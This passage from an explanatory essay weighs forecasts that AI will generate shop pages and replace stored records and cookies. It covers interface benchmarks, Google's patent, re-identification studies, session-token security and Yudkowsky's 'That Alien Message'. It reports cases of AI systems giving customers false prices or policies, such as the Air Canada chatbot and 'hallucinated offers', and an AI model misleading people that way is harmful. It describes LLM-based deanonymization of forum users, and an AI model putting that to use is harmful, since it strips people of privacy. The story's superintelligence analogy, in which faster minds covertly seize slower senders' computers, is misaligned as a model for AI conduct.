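The developers say that generated video still has trouble keeping text stable and legible, and that long sessions can lose coherence. They suggest pausing to let an image model draw screens that contain a lot of text, which would include most of a shop's checkout pages. To make the content more trustworthy, they start from real product photographs and are working on feeding in verified product data during the session. Generated screens also have to work with screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. Screen readers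 normally rely on the text and labels in a page's code, which a stream of pictures lacks.

### Do generated screens keep track of what the user did?

A generated screen can look right and still be useless for the next step. *GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having AI models imitate phone apps, using each generated screen as the starting point for the next. Some models drew each new screen as a picture and others wrote code for it, so the test covered both methods of generating an interface.

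In one part of the test, the models had to follow 500 sequences of actions recorded on real phones. The researchers measured how far each sequence could continue before the generated screens no longer supported the next action. The best model, GPT Image 2, got through an average of 16.7% of a sequence, though its screens scored 99.9 out of 100 for looking usable. Another image model, Flux.2-dev, scored 94.1 for looking usable and zero for progress.

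In the other part, an AI agent tried to complete 200 tasks inside the imitation apps. The best result came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which wrote each screen as code and could see up to three previous steps. On average, the agent reached 70.9% of the milestones in a task, compared with 51.2% when GPT-5.5 could see only the current screen. These figures may be too high, because GPT-5.5 also acted as the agent and judged the results.

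Fu and colleagues examined 200 failures by GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2. About 42% occurred because the model lacked knowledge of how the app or phone behaves. In another 33%, a small early mistake grew as the model reused its own screens. In the other 25%, typed text, saved items or selected objects were lost, although the screen often remained readable.

The last kind of failure happens when the model's input leaves out something it needs. In a real online shop, the woman can browse for an hour without looking at her basket, and the socks stay in the database. If a model's input includes only the last few screens, it has no record of the socks once none of those screens shows the basket. Developers could give the model every screen since Tuesday, and this might well work, but the saved screens would then be a stored record of the basket.

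### Facts and commitments

An AI can invent the layout of a shop's web page, but it has to look up what is in stock. If the warehouse has three pairs of red shoes, the AI needs a source for that number, such as a stock table or a camera. The number could change while a customer is reading the page.

The shoes' $80 price exists only because people accept it, and is not a physical fact. If everyone forgot about the shoes, the price would disappear even though the shoes would remain. The philosopher John Searle, in his 1995 book *The Construction of Social Reality*, called such facts institutional and distinguished them from brute facts, such as the height of a mountain. His formula for institutional facts is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a printed piece of paper counts as a $10 note in the United States.

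An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe shows what goes wrong when an AI guesses. A man walks round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he takes. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the shopping list, the man has bought the wrong things. An AI that estimates the price of the shoes is like the detective, because it can be wrong about a price that others have set. When the shop announces a price, the announcement makes it the price, which is an act Searle calls a declaration.

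A supporter of the forecast could therefore let the AI declare the price. If the shop authorises it to do so, whatever price it generates is the real one, and it has nothing to look up. This works at the moment the page appears. But once the woman accepts $80, the shop has to charge her $80 at the checkout and refund $80 if she returns the shoes in March, so something has to keep a record of that price.

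Companies can also be liable for what their AI tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a bereaved passenger after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The correct policy was on another page of the airline's website.

Critics can also overstate the role of records. Searle originally wrote that money could take the form of magnetic traces on computer disks. Another philosopher, Barry Smith, objected that the traces only represent money, and Searle accepted the correction. Likewise, the order table only represents the woman's order. If the shop deleted her entry, it would still owe her the shoes, but she would have a harder time proving it, and the shop might not know about the debt. A newly generated receipt could not settle the matter, because the same AI could produce an equally convincing one for a purchase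 that never happened.

### Where would the facts come from without web pages?

Generated pages also depend on other people's records on a larger scale. Google's prototype had to search the web for its facts, so it needed existing web pages to generate a new one. *Will AI Destroy the World Wide Web?*, in Communications of the ACM, raises a similar concern about training language models, because public web pages are a major source of training text. Many owners publish these pages because visitors bring in advertising money, so they have less reason to continue if people get their answers from a chatbot instead.

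Fortune (2025) reports that publishers accuse Google of taking their content, and that the head of the personal finance site WalletHub blocked 40,000 pages from Google.

Owners might also fill their sites with AI-written text, which could make later models worse. The opinion piece in Communications of the ACM cites a 2024 *Nature* paper which found that training models indiscriminately on other models' output causes lasting defects, as rarer kinds of content disappear. The piece also gives the counterargument that this doesn't have to happen if the AI-written text adds to human writing rather than replacing it.

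The argument is weaker for shops than for newspapers. A shop publishes its prices to sell shoes, and it doesn't need advertising income to make that worthwhile. It could stop making web pages and send AI systems a plain list of products. But someone would still have to compile the list and update it whenever a price changed.

### Letting the model query a database

The AI can read the price and stock from the shop's database, build a page around them, and send the order back when the customer buys. This answers most of the worry about invented prices. Instead of copying the price itself, the model could leave a marked space for ordinary code to fill from the database, much as the browser fetches pictures for Google's generated pages. The model then couldn't change $80 to $78, though it might still put the shoes' price beside the socks.

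Researchers from the University of Hong Kong and Microsoft Research tested a system of this kind in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). They set up ten databases, including ones for online shopping, hotels and flights. Each task began with a request, such as changing a flight booking, that left out some necessary details. One AI agent searched the database for relevant records. A second wrote the code for a form that displayed the available options and asked only for the missing details. After a simulated customer filled in the form, the first agent used the answers to change the database.

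The best version, which used a small model the researchers had trained for the job, succeeded on 58% of 300 tasks. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts left the database in exactly the right state. Without that training, the same model succeeded on 9%. The much larger Claude Opus 5 reached 47% in the same set-up.

Most of the models also did better with generated forms than in ordinary text conversations. Human reviewers compared the two on 100 tasks where the forms worked, and the forms cut the average number of exchanges from 3.4 to 1.2. For 85% of those tasks, most reviewers found the wait acceptable, which suggests that a small form can avoid the long delays of Google's full pages.

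A real shop can't give its AI three attempts at charging a card, and the best system was right on 36% of individual attempts. In an analysis of failures by four models, 52% came from forms that didn't work properly, such as a list that allowed one choice when the customer needed several, and 44.5% came from actions with the wrong details. The tasks were harder than buying a known pair of shoes, because the researchers had hidden information from the agents. Even so, these results are far from the one wrong page in 1,000 that the weak forecast allows.

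If the AI queries a database, the half of the on-demand forecast that says stored records will disappear is also wrong. The AI is then a new way to display and change those records, and its answers can be only as accurate as the records are.

*When Interfaces Speak* also relies on purpose-built software. Before the tests, the researchers wrote rules for what each database allowed and checked small programs for reading and changing it. The 300 tasks used 303 different programs for looking things up and 162 for making changes. The AI improvised the form, but it could alter a booking only through a program that people had already checked. The experiment is therefore evidence about the weak forecast. Under the medium forecast, the AI would have to work without those programs and still sell the last pair of shoes only once.

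### Google's patent on generated landing pages

Google has patented a system that would directly generate pages for other companies' online shops. US patent 12,536,233, "AI-generated content page tailored to a specific user", was filed in January 2025 and granted on January 27, 2026. According to PPC Land, a trade publication about online advertising, when someone searches for a product, the system scores the page that the top result links to. The score can depend on how many visitors buy something, how many leave quickly, or how good the design is. A page can also count as poor just because it has no product filter.

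If the score passes a threshold, the search results link to a replacement page that Google's AI has generated. The replacement can have a personalised headline, suggested filters, a chatbot and a list of products. In the patent's example, a shopper searches for the best laptops for architecture and 3D modelling, then for a particular brand. The system offers a page about that brand's laptops, adapted to the earlier searches.

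Some marketers took this as a plan to replace the whole web. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s AI Generated Landing Page Patent Is Limited To Shopping & Ads* replies that the patent's specific examples all concern shopping or advertising, and none concern news or other editorial pages. A patent also doesn't prove that a company will build the product. Even within shopping, generated pages raise the question of who has the authority to make an offer. Joshua Squires of the marketing agency Amsive complained, according to PPC Land, that one of Google's existing AI advertising tools already produces "hallucinated offers". If a generated page showed the red shoes at $60, the customer would see an offer in the shop's name that the shop had never made.

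The patent leaves much of the existing shop in place. The generated page can carry a button that leads to a product page, and it needs a source for its list of products. One of the patent's claims also allows the system to reuse the generated page for future searches, in which case later visitors would get a page made earlier, as they do today. The system can adapt the laptop page to the shopper's earlier searches only because Google has kept them, linked to that person's account.

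## Can a cookie be replaced by recognising the visitor?

In the strong forecast, shops use no cookies, because an AI can work out from the visit itself whatever the shops used to read from them. How well this could work depends on what the cookie is for. Companies use cookies to guess what a visitor might buy, to recognise returning customers, and to check that a request comes from someone who has logged in. Mistaking a stranger for a logged-in customer could let the stranger spend that customer's money, which is a more serious error than showing someone an irrelevant advert.

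### Guessing what the visitor wants

If the woman looks at the red shoes and then opens a news site, she may see an advert for the same shoes. This is often done with a third-party cookie, which belongs to an advertising company rather than to the site she is visiting. The company has code on both sites, so her browser sends it the same cookie from each, and it can add the shoes to a profile of her interests. Shops can also base recommendations on their own sales. Amazon can recommend bubble wrap to someone buying packing tape because many earlier customers bought both.

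In *AI, networks and Mechanical Turks*, technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that a language model could manage with much less of this history. Amazon's records should link tape and bubble wrap to lightbulbs and smoke detectors, but they don't show why people buy them together. A language model has learned from a huge amount of writing about people's lives, so it might infer that a customer buying these things is moving house and suggest home insurance and broadband. Amazon probably couldn't get those suggestions from its purchase data. A new shop could rent such a model and make sensible recommendations before it had any customers of its own.

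Evans accepts that the service would still need to see what each person does. The model in his example doesn't need the purchases of a million strangers, but it does need to be told that this customer bought tape. Even then, the customer might need the tape for weekly parcels of old clothes sold online, rather than for moving house. A change of delivery address would help to show which, but the shop could detect the change only if it had kept the old address.

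General knowledge also has gaps. In *ALIGNUI*, Liu, Sra and Xiao (2026) asked people which on-screen controls they preferred for editing photographs. For the most predictable way to adjust lightness, seven out of ten people chose preset buttons, whereas the language model GPT-4o suggested a number box with up and down arrows. The researchers then collected 720 preferences from 50 people across eight tasks and gave them to GPT-4o, which chose controls for six new tasks. In a second study, 72 other people generally preferred these controls to the ones GPT-4o chose without the data.

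GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might have done better. Participants also saw the model's reasons for each choice, which may have influenced them. Still, the experiment is some evidence that asking real people provides information a model doesn't already have. It doesn't show that a shop needs this woman's history, because the useful data came from a group of strangers.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

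An AI that is supposed to give people what they want faces a more basic problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person's behaviour as

p(R) = π

R is a reward function, which scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, along with any mistakes and biases. The result, π, is what the person does in each situation. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

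Suppose the woman always picks boots when a shop offers her boots or sandals. She might like boots and choose well, hate boots and reliably choose what she hates, or have no preference and pick boots out of habit. All three explanations fit the same purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any set of wants is compatible with any behaviour, because some way of turning wants into choices would always produce that behaviour from those wants. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, since the result holds even if an observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

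Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that we can't reject the explanation that she hates boots and always buys them as needlessly complicated, because it is hardly more complicated than the sensible one. It can be built from the sensible p and R by reversing every score in R and having the planner reverse the scores again before using them. The behaviour stays the same, and the description grows only by the two instructions to reverse. The explanation that she has no preferences at all may be even shorter than the sensible one. The argument depends on writing these descriptions in a reasonable language, and a reasonable language is as hard to define as a natural reference machine.

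People often work out what their friends want. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because humans share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that an AI would need to get similar assumptions from somewhere other than the behaviour it observes. It might then guess preferences well. An AI without those assumptions could still predict that the woman will buy boots, which is all that many advertisers need, but it would have trouble deciding whether she wants the fourth pair she orders late at night or will regret it.

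### Google's attempt to replace third-party cookies

Google spent about six years trying to replace third-party cookies in its Chrome browser through its Privacy Sandbox project. One early proposal, FLoC, would have grouped people with similar browsing habits and let advertisers see each person's group. Digital rights campaigners objected that this would make discrimination and predatory advertising worse, as Fortune (2024) recounts, and Google replaced it with a system called Topics. With Topics, Chrome inferred a few broad interests from a person's recent browsing and gave some of them to advertisers, occasionally adding a random one. The advertisers didn't learn which sites the person had visited.

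Google repeatedly postponed the end of third-party cookies, partly because the UK's competition regulator was concerned that the plan would harm competitors. In July 2024 Google decided to keep the cookies. Chavez (2025) announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Google would retire Topics and most of the other Privacy Sandbox tools, citing low adoption. Xiao (2025), a Chrome engineer, set out the plan for removing Topics in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. About 13% of page loads used Topics at the time.

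For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, researchers in Italy (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) used a program to visit 10,000 popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. They found traditional third-party cookies on 75% of sites. The only part of Google's project in wide use was a new kind of cookie that an outside company can read only on the site where it was set, which they found on about half the sites.

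Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* describes an experiment in which Google randomly gave some Chrome users third-party cookies, some the Privacy Sandbox tools, and some neither. Across 200 million advert views, removing the cookies cut publishers' advertising revenue by about 35%. The new tools recovered only about 4% of that loss, partly because few companies had adopted them and because they made adverts load more slowly. Google (2024) reported more favourably on its own test, saying that the tools and other privacy-focused methods could help publishers recover revenue.

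This episode is weak evidence about how well a superintelligence could infer interests, because Google designed Topics to hide most of what the browser knew, which left advertisers little to reason from. It is better evidence about what companies will do. Most companies had little reason to rely on a guess while cookies were available and made more money. Topics also depended on a stored browsing history, although it kept that history on the person's own device. Grib and colleagues point to several studies in which the topics a browser disclosed over time could be enough to pick out its user.

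### How few clues single a person out

To recognise the woman without a cookie, the shop would have to pick her out using clues such as those topics. As calculated earlier, this takes about 33 bits for one person out of everyone alive, or 20 for one customer in a million. Cook estimates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that a US postcode, a sex and a date of birth together provide 29.7 bits if they are independent, which is more than the 28 to 29 needed to pick one person from the US population.

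In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that these three facts were enough to single out 87% of Americans. The figure fell to 53% with a town instead of a postcode, and to 18% with a county. Golle repeated the analysis with 2000 census data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63% for the postcode version. The postcode figures fall short of 100% partly because people are not spread evenly. In a university town, for example, thousands of students share a postcode and were born within a few years of each other.

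Singling someone out is also different from learning their name. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that Sweeney later tried to name volunteers who had put their DNA data online. Of the 579 who had given their postcode, sex and date of birth, she named 241 (42%) using voter rolls and other public records, and nearly all of the names were correct. She could do this only because other people had kept lists of names.

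Records of behaviour can be even more distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone records. The places were only as precise as the area around a phone mast, and the times were to the nearest hour. Critics suggested that this would stop working in much larger datasets. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimated that four points would still single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. That estimate relies on a statistical model. The paper's more cautious mathematical argument guarantees only 22% with four points, but 87% with five.

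People can also be recognised by their film ratings. In 2006 Netflix published the ratings of about 480,000 subscribers with the names removed. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that eight ratings and their dates could single out 99% of the records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. The method gave more weight to obscure films, because knowing that someone has watched a blockbuster rules out few people. It gave no match when the best candidate was not clearly better than the second best.

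An online shop can use different clues, such as the list of fonts installed in a visitor's browser, which Hayes (2014) noted some companies were already using to track people. Collecting such details is called fingerprinting. It can work well on a computer that its owner has customised, but two phones of the same model with the factory settings may look almost identical.

All of these studies compare new clues with an existing record. That matters for the strong forecast, because the shop could use 33 bits to identify a visitor without learning that she bought boots last winter. To know about the boots, it still needs a customer table or an AI that has kept the same information. Recognition might therefore replace the cookie but not the records behind it. It could even work better than a cookie in some situations. If the woman buys a new phone, the shop can't use her old cookie until she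 logs in, but it might still recognise her by her habits.

### What language models added

The older methods needed neat tables of ratings or locations. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that language models can do something similar with ordinary writing. The models summarise what an account's posts reveal about its owner, look for similar people, and compare the most promising candidates. If none is convincing, the system gives no answer.

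Judging such a system requires measuring both precision (the share of claimed matches that are right) and recall (the share of true matches that are found). A system that makes only one match, and gets it right, has perfect precision but may have very low recall.

The researchers first took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each account to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), and 90% of the identifications it made were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

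In a larger test, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the threshold set for 99% precision, it found 45.1% of the matches. A version of the method that Narayanan and Shmatikov had used on Netflix found 0.1%. This is strong evidence for the forecast's supporters, because much of the information was already there and better reasoning made it usable.

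Lermen and colleagues also ran a test that gave the system less information. They split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets, one from a general film forum and one from more specialised film forums. The system had to match each person's two sets using only their views on films. At 99% precision, it found 2.8% of the matches, up from 1.4% when the model did less reasoning. The number of films made a much bigger difference. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of the matches for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

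Recall also falls as the number of candidates grows, though slowly. In the LinkedIn test, at 90% precision, it fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated from this trend to estimate 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, but nobody has tested the system on pools that large.

They also warn that their results may be too optimistic. People who link their accounts publicly are probably less careful about privacy than others, and two halves of one account are more alike than two separate accounts. The models may also have memorised some of the posts during training. But the researchers also tried the system on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, who had not made themselves easy to find in this way. It appeared to identify nine correctly, although they had to check the answers by hand and could not be certain.

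An online shop normally has much less evidence than years of forum posts provide. A visitor may buy a pair of shoes without writing a sentence. If she shopped by talking to an AI, as some forecasters expect, the shop would have far more of the kind of evidence that made these matches possible.

### When one false match in a million is too many

A method that seems extremely accurate can still be wrong most of the time when the pool is large. Suppose a shop has ten million customers, and an AI compares each visitor's behaviour with all of their records. It always recognises the right customer, and when it compares the visitor with someone else's record, it wrongly declares a match only once in a million times. For a returning customer, it will produce one true match and about ten false ones:

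10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If a test wrongly matches one customer in a million, a search of ten million customers will return about eleven records, the right one and about ten false matches. An AI that picked one of the eleven at random would be right only 9% of the time. The test provides about 20 bits of information, but picking one customer out of ten million takes about 23. To get 99% precision, the shop would need a false match rate of about one in a billion.

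A better AI could rank the eleven candidates instead of choosing at random, which would help if the clues fit one of them best. But if the woman shares a tablet with her sister and both browse for shoes in the evening, the clues may fit the two equally well. A cookie has the same problem, because it identifies a browser rather than a person.

New visitors add another source of error, since they have no record to match. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

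Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of visitors who really are in the records, and no longer stands for behaviour. TPR is the recall, FMR is the share of returning customers whom the system confuses with someone else, and FPIR is the share of new visitors whom it mistakes for customers. Suppose these three rates are 90%, 1% and 2%. Out of 10,000 visitors, the results would be:

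| Returning customers | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 150 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 190 | 83% |
| 100 | 90 | 199 | 31% |

The AI is equally good in every row, but its answers become much less reliable as returning customers become rarer. It can remedy this by answering only when the evidence is very strong, but it then recognises fewer people. Lermen and colleagues calculated that, with this approach, their method could keep 90% precision and still find about 9% of the true matches even if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

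Whether that is good enough depends on what the shop does next. A mistake is harmless if the shop only puts boots at the top of the page, but if it shows the visitor past orders, a mistake reveals a customer's purchases to a stranger.

### Proving that someone has logged in

Logging in requires authentication, which even perfect recognition of honest customers would not provide, because the shop also has to refuse anyone pretending to be the woman. If one AI can learn her habits from the traces she leaves, a thief with an equally capable AI may be able to learn them from the same traces and imitate them. The thief might also record her typing and replay it. Authentication therefore needs something that an impostor cannot work out or copy.

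A session token meets the first of these requirements. Suppose the shop makes each 128-bit token by measuring electronic noise. The token has no connection with who the woman is, so it leaves no trace in her typing, her purchases or anything else she does. An AI that had watched every moment of her life, but had not seen the token, would have one chance in 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) of guessing it, the same as an AI that knew nothing about her. This is an information limit. No amount of computing power would help, because the observations do not contain the answer.

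Most real tokens are pseudo-random and are protected in a different way. The server gathers a short random number, called a seed, and a fixed calculation stretches it into a long series of numbers that look random. Suppose the seed has 256 bits, and a thief logs in to his own account three times in a row to collect three tokens with 384 bits in total. Almost certainly, only one seed could have produced them. The three tokens then determine the seed and every other token made from it until the server adds fresh randomness.

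Finding that seed by trial and error could take up to 2²⁵⁶ guesses, a 78-digit number. This is a computational limit, because the answer is in the data but takes too many steps to find. The limit depends on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that a problem has no fast solution. A superintelligence might find a shortcut that people have missed, and AI models found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography in 2026.

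Careless design can make a secret much easier to infer. In 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, graduate students at Berkeley, discovered that the Netscape browser created its encryption keys from the time of day and two other numbers that were often easy to guess. Because the keys weren't properly random, an attacker could narrow down the possibilities enough to try them all.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology currently requires session secrets to contain at least 64 bits from an approved random generator. The 2025 version of a widely used security standard from OWASP, a non-profit organisation, sets the minimum at 128. The extra length matters because a thief may be happy to break into any account, so a guess can match any logged-in customer's secret. If a million customers are logged in and the thief can try 10,000 guesses a second, finding a 64-bit secret would take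 about 58 years on average. With 128 bits, it would take about a billion trillion years.

A sensible thief would steal the token instead, for example by infecting the woman's computer. Inference can help here. If a familiar token suddenly arrives from another country and the typing is unfamiliar, the shop can ask for the password again. Behaviour is then an extra check on the token rather than a replacement for it.

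The shop could also replace the token with another kind of secret. Many sites now offer passkeys, which keep a secret key on the customer's phone. The phone uses the key to answer a challenge from the site without revealing the key. A shop could in principle require such an answer with every request instead of using a login cookie. But the phone would still have to store the secret key, and the shop would have to store a matching public key to check the answers. Face recognition would likewise need a stored description of the customer's face.

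### Tracking without cookies may still need consent

Removing cookies could lead to more consent pop-ups in the European Union, though supporters of the forecast sometimes hope it will eliminate them. The main rule behind the pop-ups, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, covers storing information on someone's device and gaining access to information already stored there. Guidelines adopted by the European Data Protection Board in 2024 explain that this can include fingerprinting, so a shop that recognised visitors by their fonts and settings might need their consent.

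The same rule exempts storage that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has asked for. This normally covers cookies for a shopping basket or a login. If the shop replaced its basket cookie with fingerprinting, it could have to ask for permission it didn't need before.

General data protection law also applies, even if the AI never learns the visitor's name. Farzanehfar and colleagues explain that European regulators decide whether data are anonymous partly by asking whether anyone could use them to single out a person or link her records. Typing rhythm can count as biometric data when a company uses it to identify someone, and the law usually forbids this use without explicit consent or another specific exception.

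Asking for consent does not guarantee that a site will respect the answer. Grib and colleagues found that some sites used Google's tools before visitors had made a choice or after they had refused. Earlier research had traced such behaviour mainly to badly configured consent software. A visitor can check which cookies her browser has stored and delete them. She would have no such control if a shop recognised her by the way she types, so the shop would have to offer another way to refuse. It would then need to store her refusal somewhere to respect it on her next visit.

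## How much can be inferred from a few observations?

An AI matching a visitor to a stored record only has to find an answer already in the shop's tables. In the strong forecast there are no tables, so the AI has to work out what it needs from the visit itself. The boldest argument that it could do so comes from *That Alien Message*, where Yudkowsky claims that people make very poor use of what they observe.

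### The message in the stars

*That Alien Message* is a short story that includes an argument. In a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. People read the pattern as binary code. After about seven weeks they have 4,194,304 bits, and the stars stop changing for ten years.

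Researchers notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 and that the message roughly repeats after every 512 groups, which suggests that the groups form rows in a grid. After years of study, two theories remain. The grid is either a view of objects in a five-dimensional space or the starting point for a simple computation. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third grid shows how the objects' motion changes and forces a major revision, and by the fifth, people know almost exactly what to expect. Much later, they take control of the senders' computers. The senders never notice, because they are less intelligent and think far more slowly.

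Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to the humans in the story. He argues that our own civilisation would think of general relativity if it had ten years to study each frame of a video, and that a superintelligence could do as much thinking between frames. By the third frame of a falling apple, he says, relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newton's mechanics might rank higher, but "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that a bent blade of grass might suggest it from the first frame. Part of his reason is that mathematicians often invent what physicists later need. Bernhard Riemann, for example, worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it.

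This claim is about thinking of a theory, which is easier than showing that the theory is true. Even in the story, a civilisation full of Einsteins can't choose between its last two theories until it gets more data.

### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky measures human performance against Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the observations. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more, as they do in Legg and Hutter's formula. The method discards any program whose output doesn't match the observations so far, then predicts the next bit by combining the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights.

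Suppose the observations are 01010101. One program, 12 bits long, prints 01 forever. Another, 20 bits long, prints 01 four times and then prints only ones. Both programs fit the observations, but the first has 2⁸ = 256 times the weight because it is 8 bits shorter. Considering only these two programs, the odds are 256 to 1 that the next bit is 0.

No computer can run the full method, for the same reason that nobody can build AIXI, which uses it to predict. But Solomonoff proved how well it would perform. Call the process that really produces the bits μ, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest description. At step t, let p_t be the true probability that the next bit is 1, and let m_t be the probability that the method gives it. Then

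Σ E[(m_t − p_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

The sum covers every step, forever, and E means the average over the sequences that μ might produce.

The proof relies on μ being one of the hypotheses. Its starting weight is at least 2^(−K(μ)), so the combined prediction gives any sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. Over any length of time, the method therefore loses at most K(μ) bits compared with someone who knew μ from the start. A standard inequality converts this limit into a bound on squared error, which introduces the factor ln 2 / 2, about 0.35.

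If the laws of physics can be written in 500 bits and produce the data by themselves, the method's total squared error is at most about 173. Each time it gives a 50% chance to an outcome that is certain, it adds 0.25 to that total, so it could do this at most about 693 times, even over trillions of bits of data. This strongly supports the idea that a good enough reasoner needs little data to learn simple laws.

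### What the error bound leaves out

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen, so the method could predict a million frames of an empty garden almost perfectly and then be badly wrong when the apple appears.

It also concerns predictions rather than explanations. If two theories imply the same pixels, the method predicts those pixels equally well whichever theory is true, and it need not give the true theory more weight.

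More seriously, K(μ) has to cover everything that produces the data. For a video, this includes the camera, the lighting, the apple, the leaves behind it and the laws of physics. If describing all that takes a million bits, the limit on the total error rises from 173 to about 347,000, which allows nearly 1.4 million coin-toss guesses. A shop's visitors are closer to this case than to the 500-bit one, because each person adds details that can't be derived from general laws.

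Yudkowsky's claim about relativity is trivially true of the ideal method, which considers every theory a computer can simulate, even before the camera is switched on. A real machine can't examine them all, so for it the claim has to mean that relativity would be among the few theories worth examining. Whether it would be depends on what the frames contain.

### Three frames of a falling apple

A colour frame of 640 × 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, holds 7,372,800 bits. Three frames hold about 22 million, far more than 500. But most of those bits describe the colour of the apple and the background. The frames could support relativity over Newton's theory only if some of their bits would differ depending on which theory was true.

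At the Earth's surface, relativity changes the fall of an apple by roughly 7 parts in 10¹⁰. In a video shot at 30 frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame falls about 2.2 centimetres by the third. The relativistic correction to that distance is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the width of an atom. If the picture covers one metre from top to bottom, the correction is about seven billionths of a pixel.

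Each colour in a pixel has only 256 levels of brightness, so even a sharp edge between black and white would have to move by about 1/250 of a pixel to change the recorded value. Combining the few hundred pixels around the apple's edge would improve the measurement, but not by a factor of half a million. A perfect camera wouldn't solve the problem either, because Newton's theory with very slightly stronger gravity would predict the same fall.

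Suppose relativity takes 100 more bits to write as a program than Newton's theory does. It then starts with about 10⁻³⁰ times the weight of Newton's theory. The two theories predict the same frames, so this ratio is unchanged after the third frame. More thinking can't change it either, so the limit comes from the information in the frames.

### titotal's objections

titotal answers a stronger version of the claim, in which Newton's law of gravity would rank near the top after three frames and relativity would look fairly likely from one frame each of the apple and the grass. titotal agrees that an AI could learn a lot from the first few images. If the apple turned slightly between frames, for example, the AI could guess that it was a solid object in three dimensions. But the gains soon shrink, because the 21st frame shows little that the first 20 did not.

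One objection is that a scientist has to separate the effect of interest from everything else. By Newton's law of gravitation, two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which gives each an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². (titotal's figure for the acceleration is less than a tenth of this, apparently because of a missing division by the apple's mass.) In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, roughly the width of a dozen atoms. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the gravitational force between the apples.

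In a video, the two apples would fall side by side, and an observer who knew nothing of the Earth could reasonably conclude that objects do not attract one another. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate hanging balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, so nobody would record such an experiment by accident.

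titotal also lists rival theories. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything equally, or objects might naturally accelerate. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture, so a preference for simplicity could count against it. Even an AI that thought of attraction between masses would have to find out whether it weakens with the square of the distance, the cube, or in some other way.

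The historical evidence for relativity came from effects that would not show up in a video of an apple. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts, though titotal gives the figure as 38. Relativity also predicts that starlight grazing the Sun will bend by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers checked by photographing stars during an eclipse.

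Near the end, titotal reveals that both sample images are computer graphics, and that the software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that deduced relativity from the images would be wrong about how they were produced, and it couldn't tell this from the images alone.

### What the replies get right

Some readers who replied to titotal thought the discussion focused too much on the apple's fall. A photograph also records how light behaves. The shading and the water drops on the apple show how light reflects and bends, and slight colour fringes show that the lens bends different colours by different amounts. An AI might work from there to the equations of electromagnetism and then, as Einstein did, to special relativity. This route is more promising than measuring the fall, but as another reader noted, ordinary cameras blur or miss the finer details of light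 that would help most, such as the dark lines in the Sun's spectrum.

Geometry also rules out some of titotal's alternatives. If an influence spreads evenly from a point in three-dimensional space, it covers four times the area at twice the distance, so the simplest guess is that it weakens with the square of the distance. The accelerating spaceship is also less damaging to Yudkowsky's argument than it looks. Einstein started from the idea that a person in a closed lift can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. An AI that saw everything fall at the same rate would have the same clue, though Einstein also had centuries of measurements showing how widely that pattern held.

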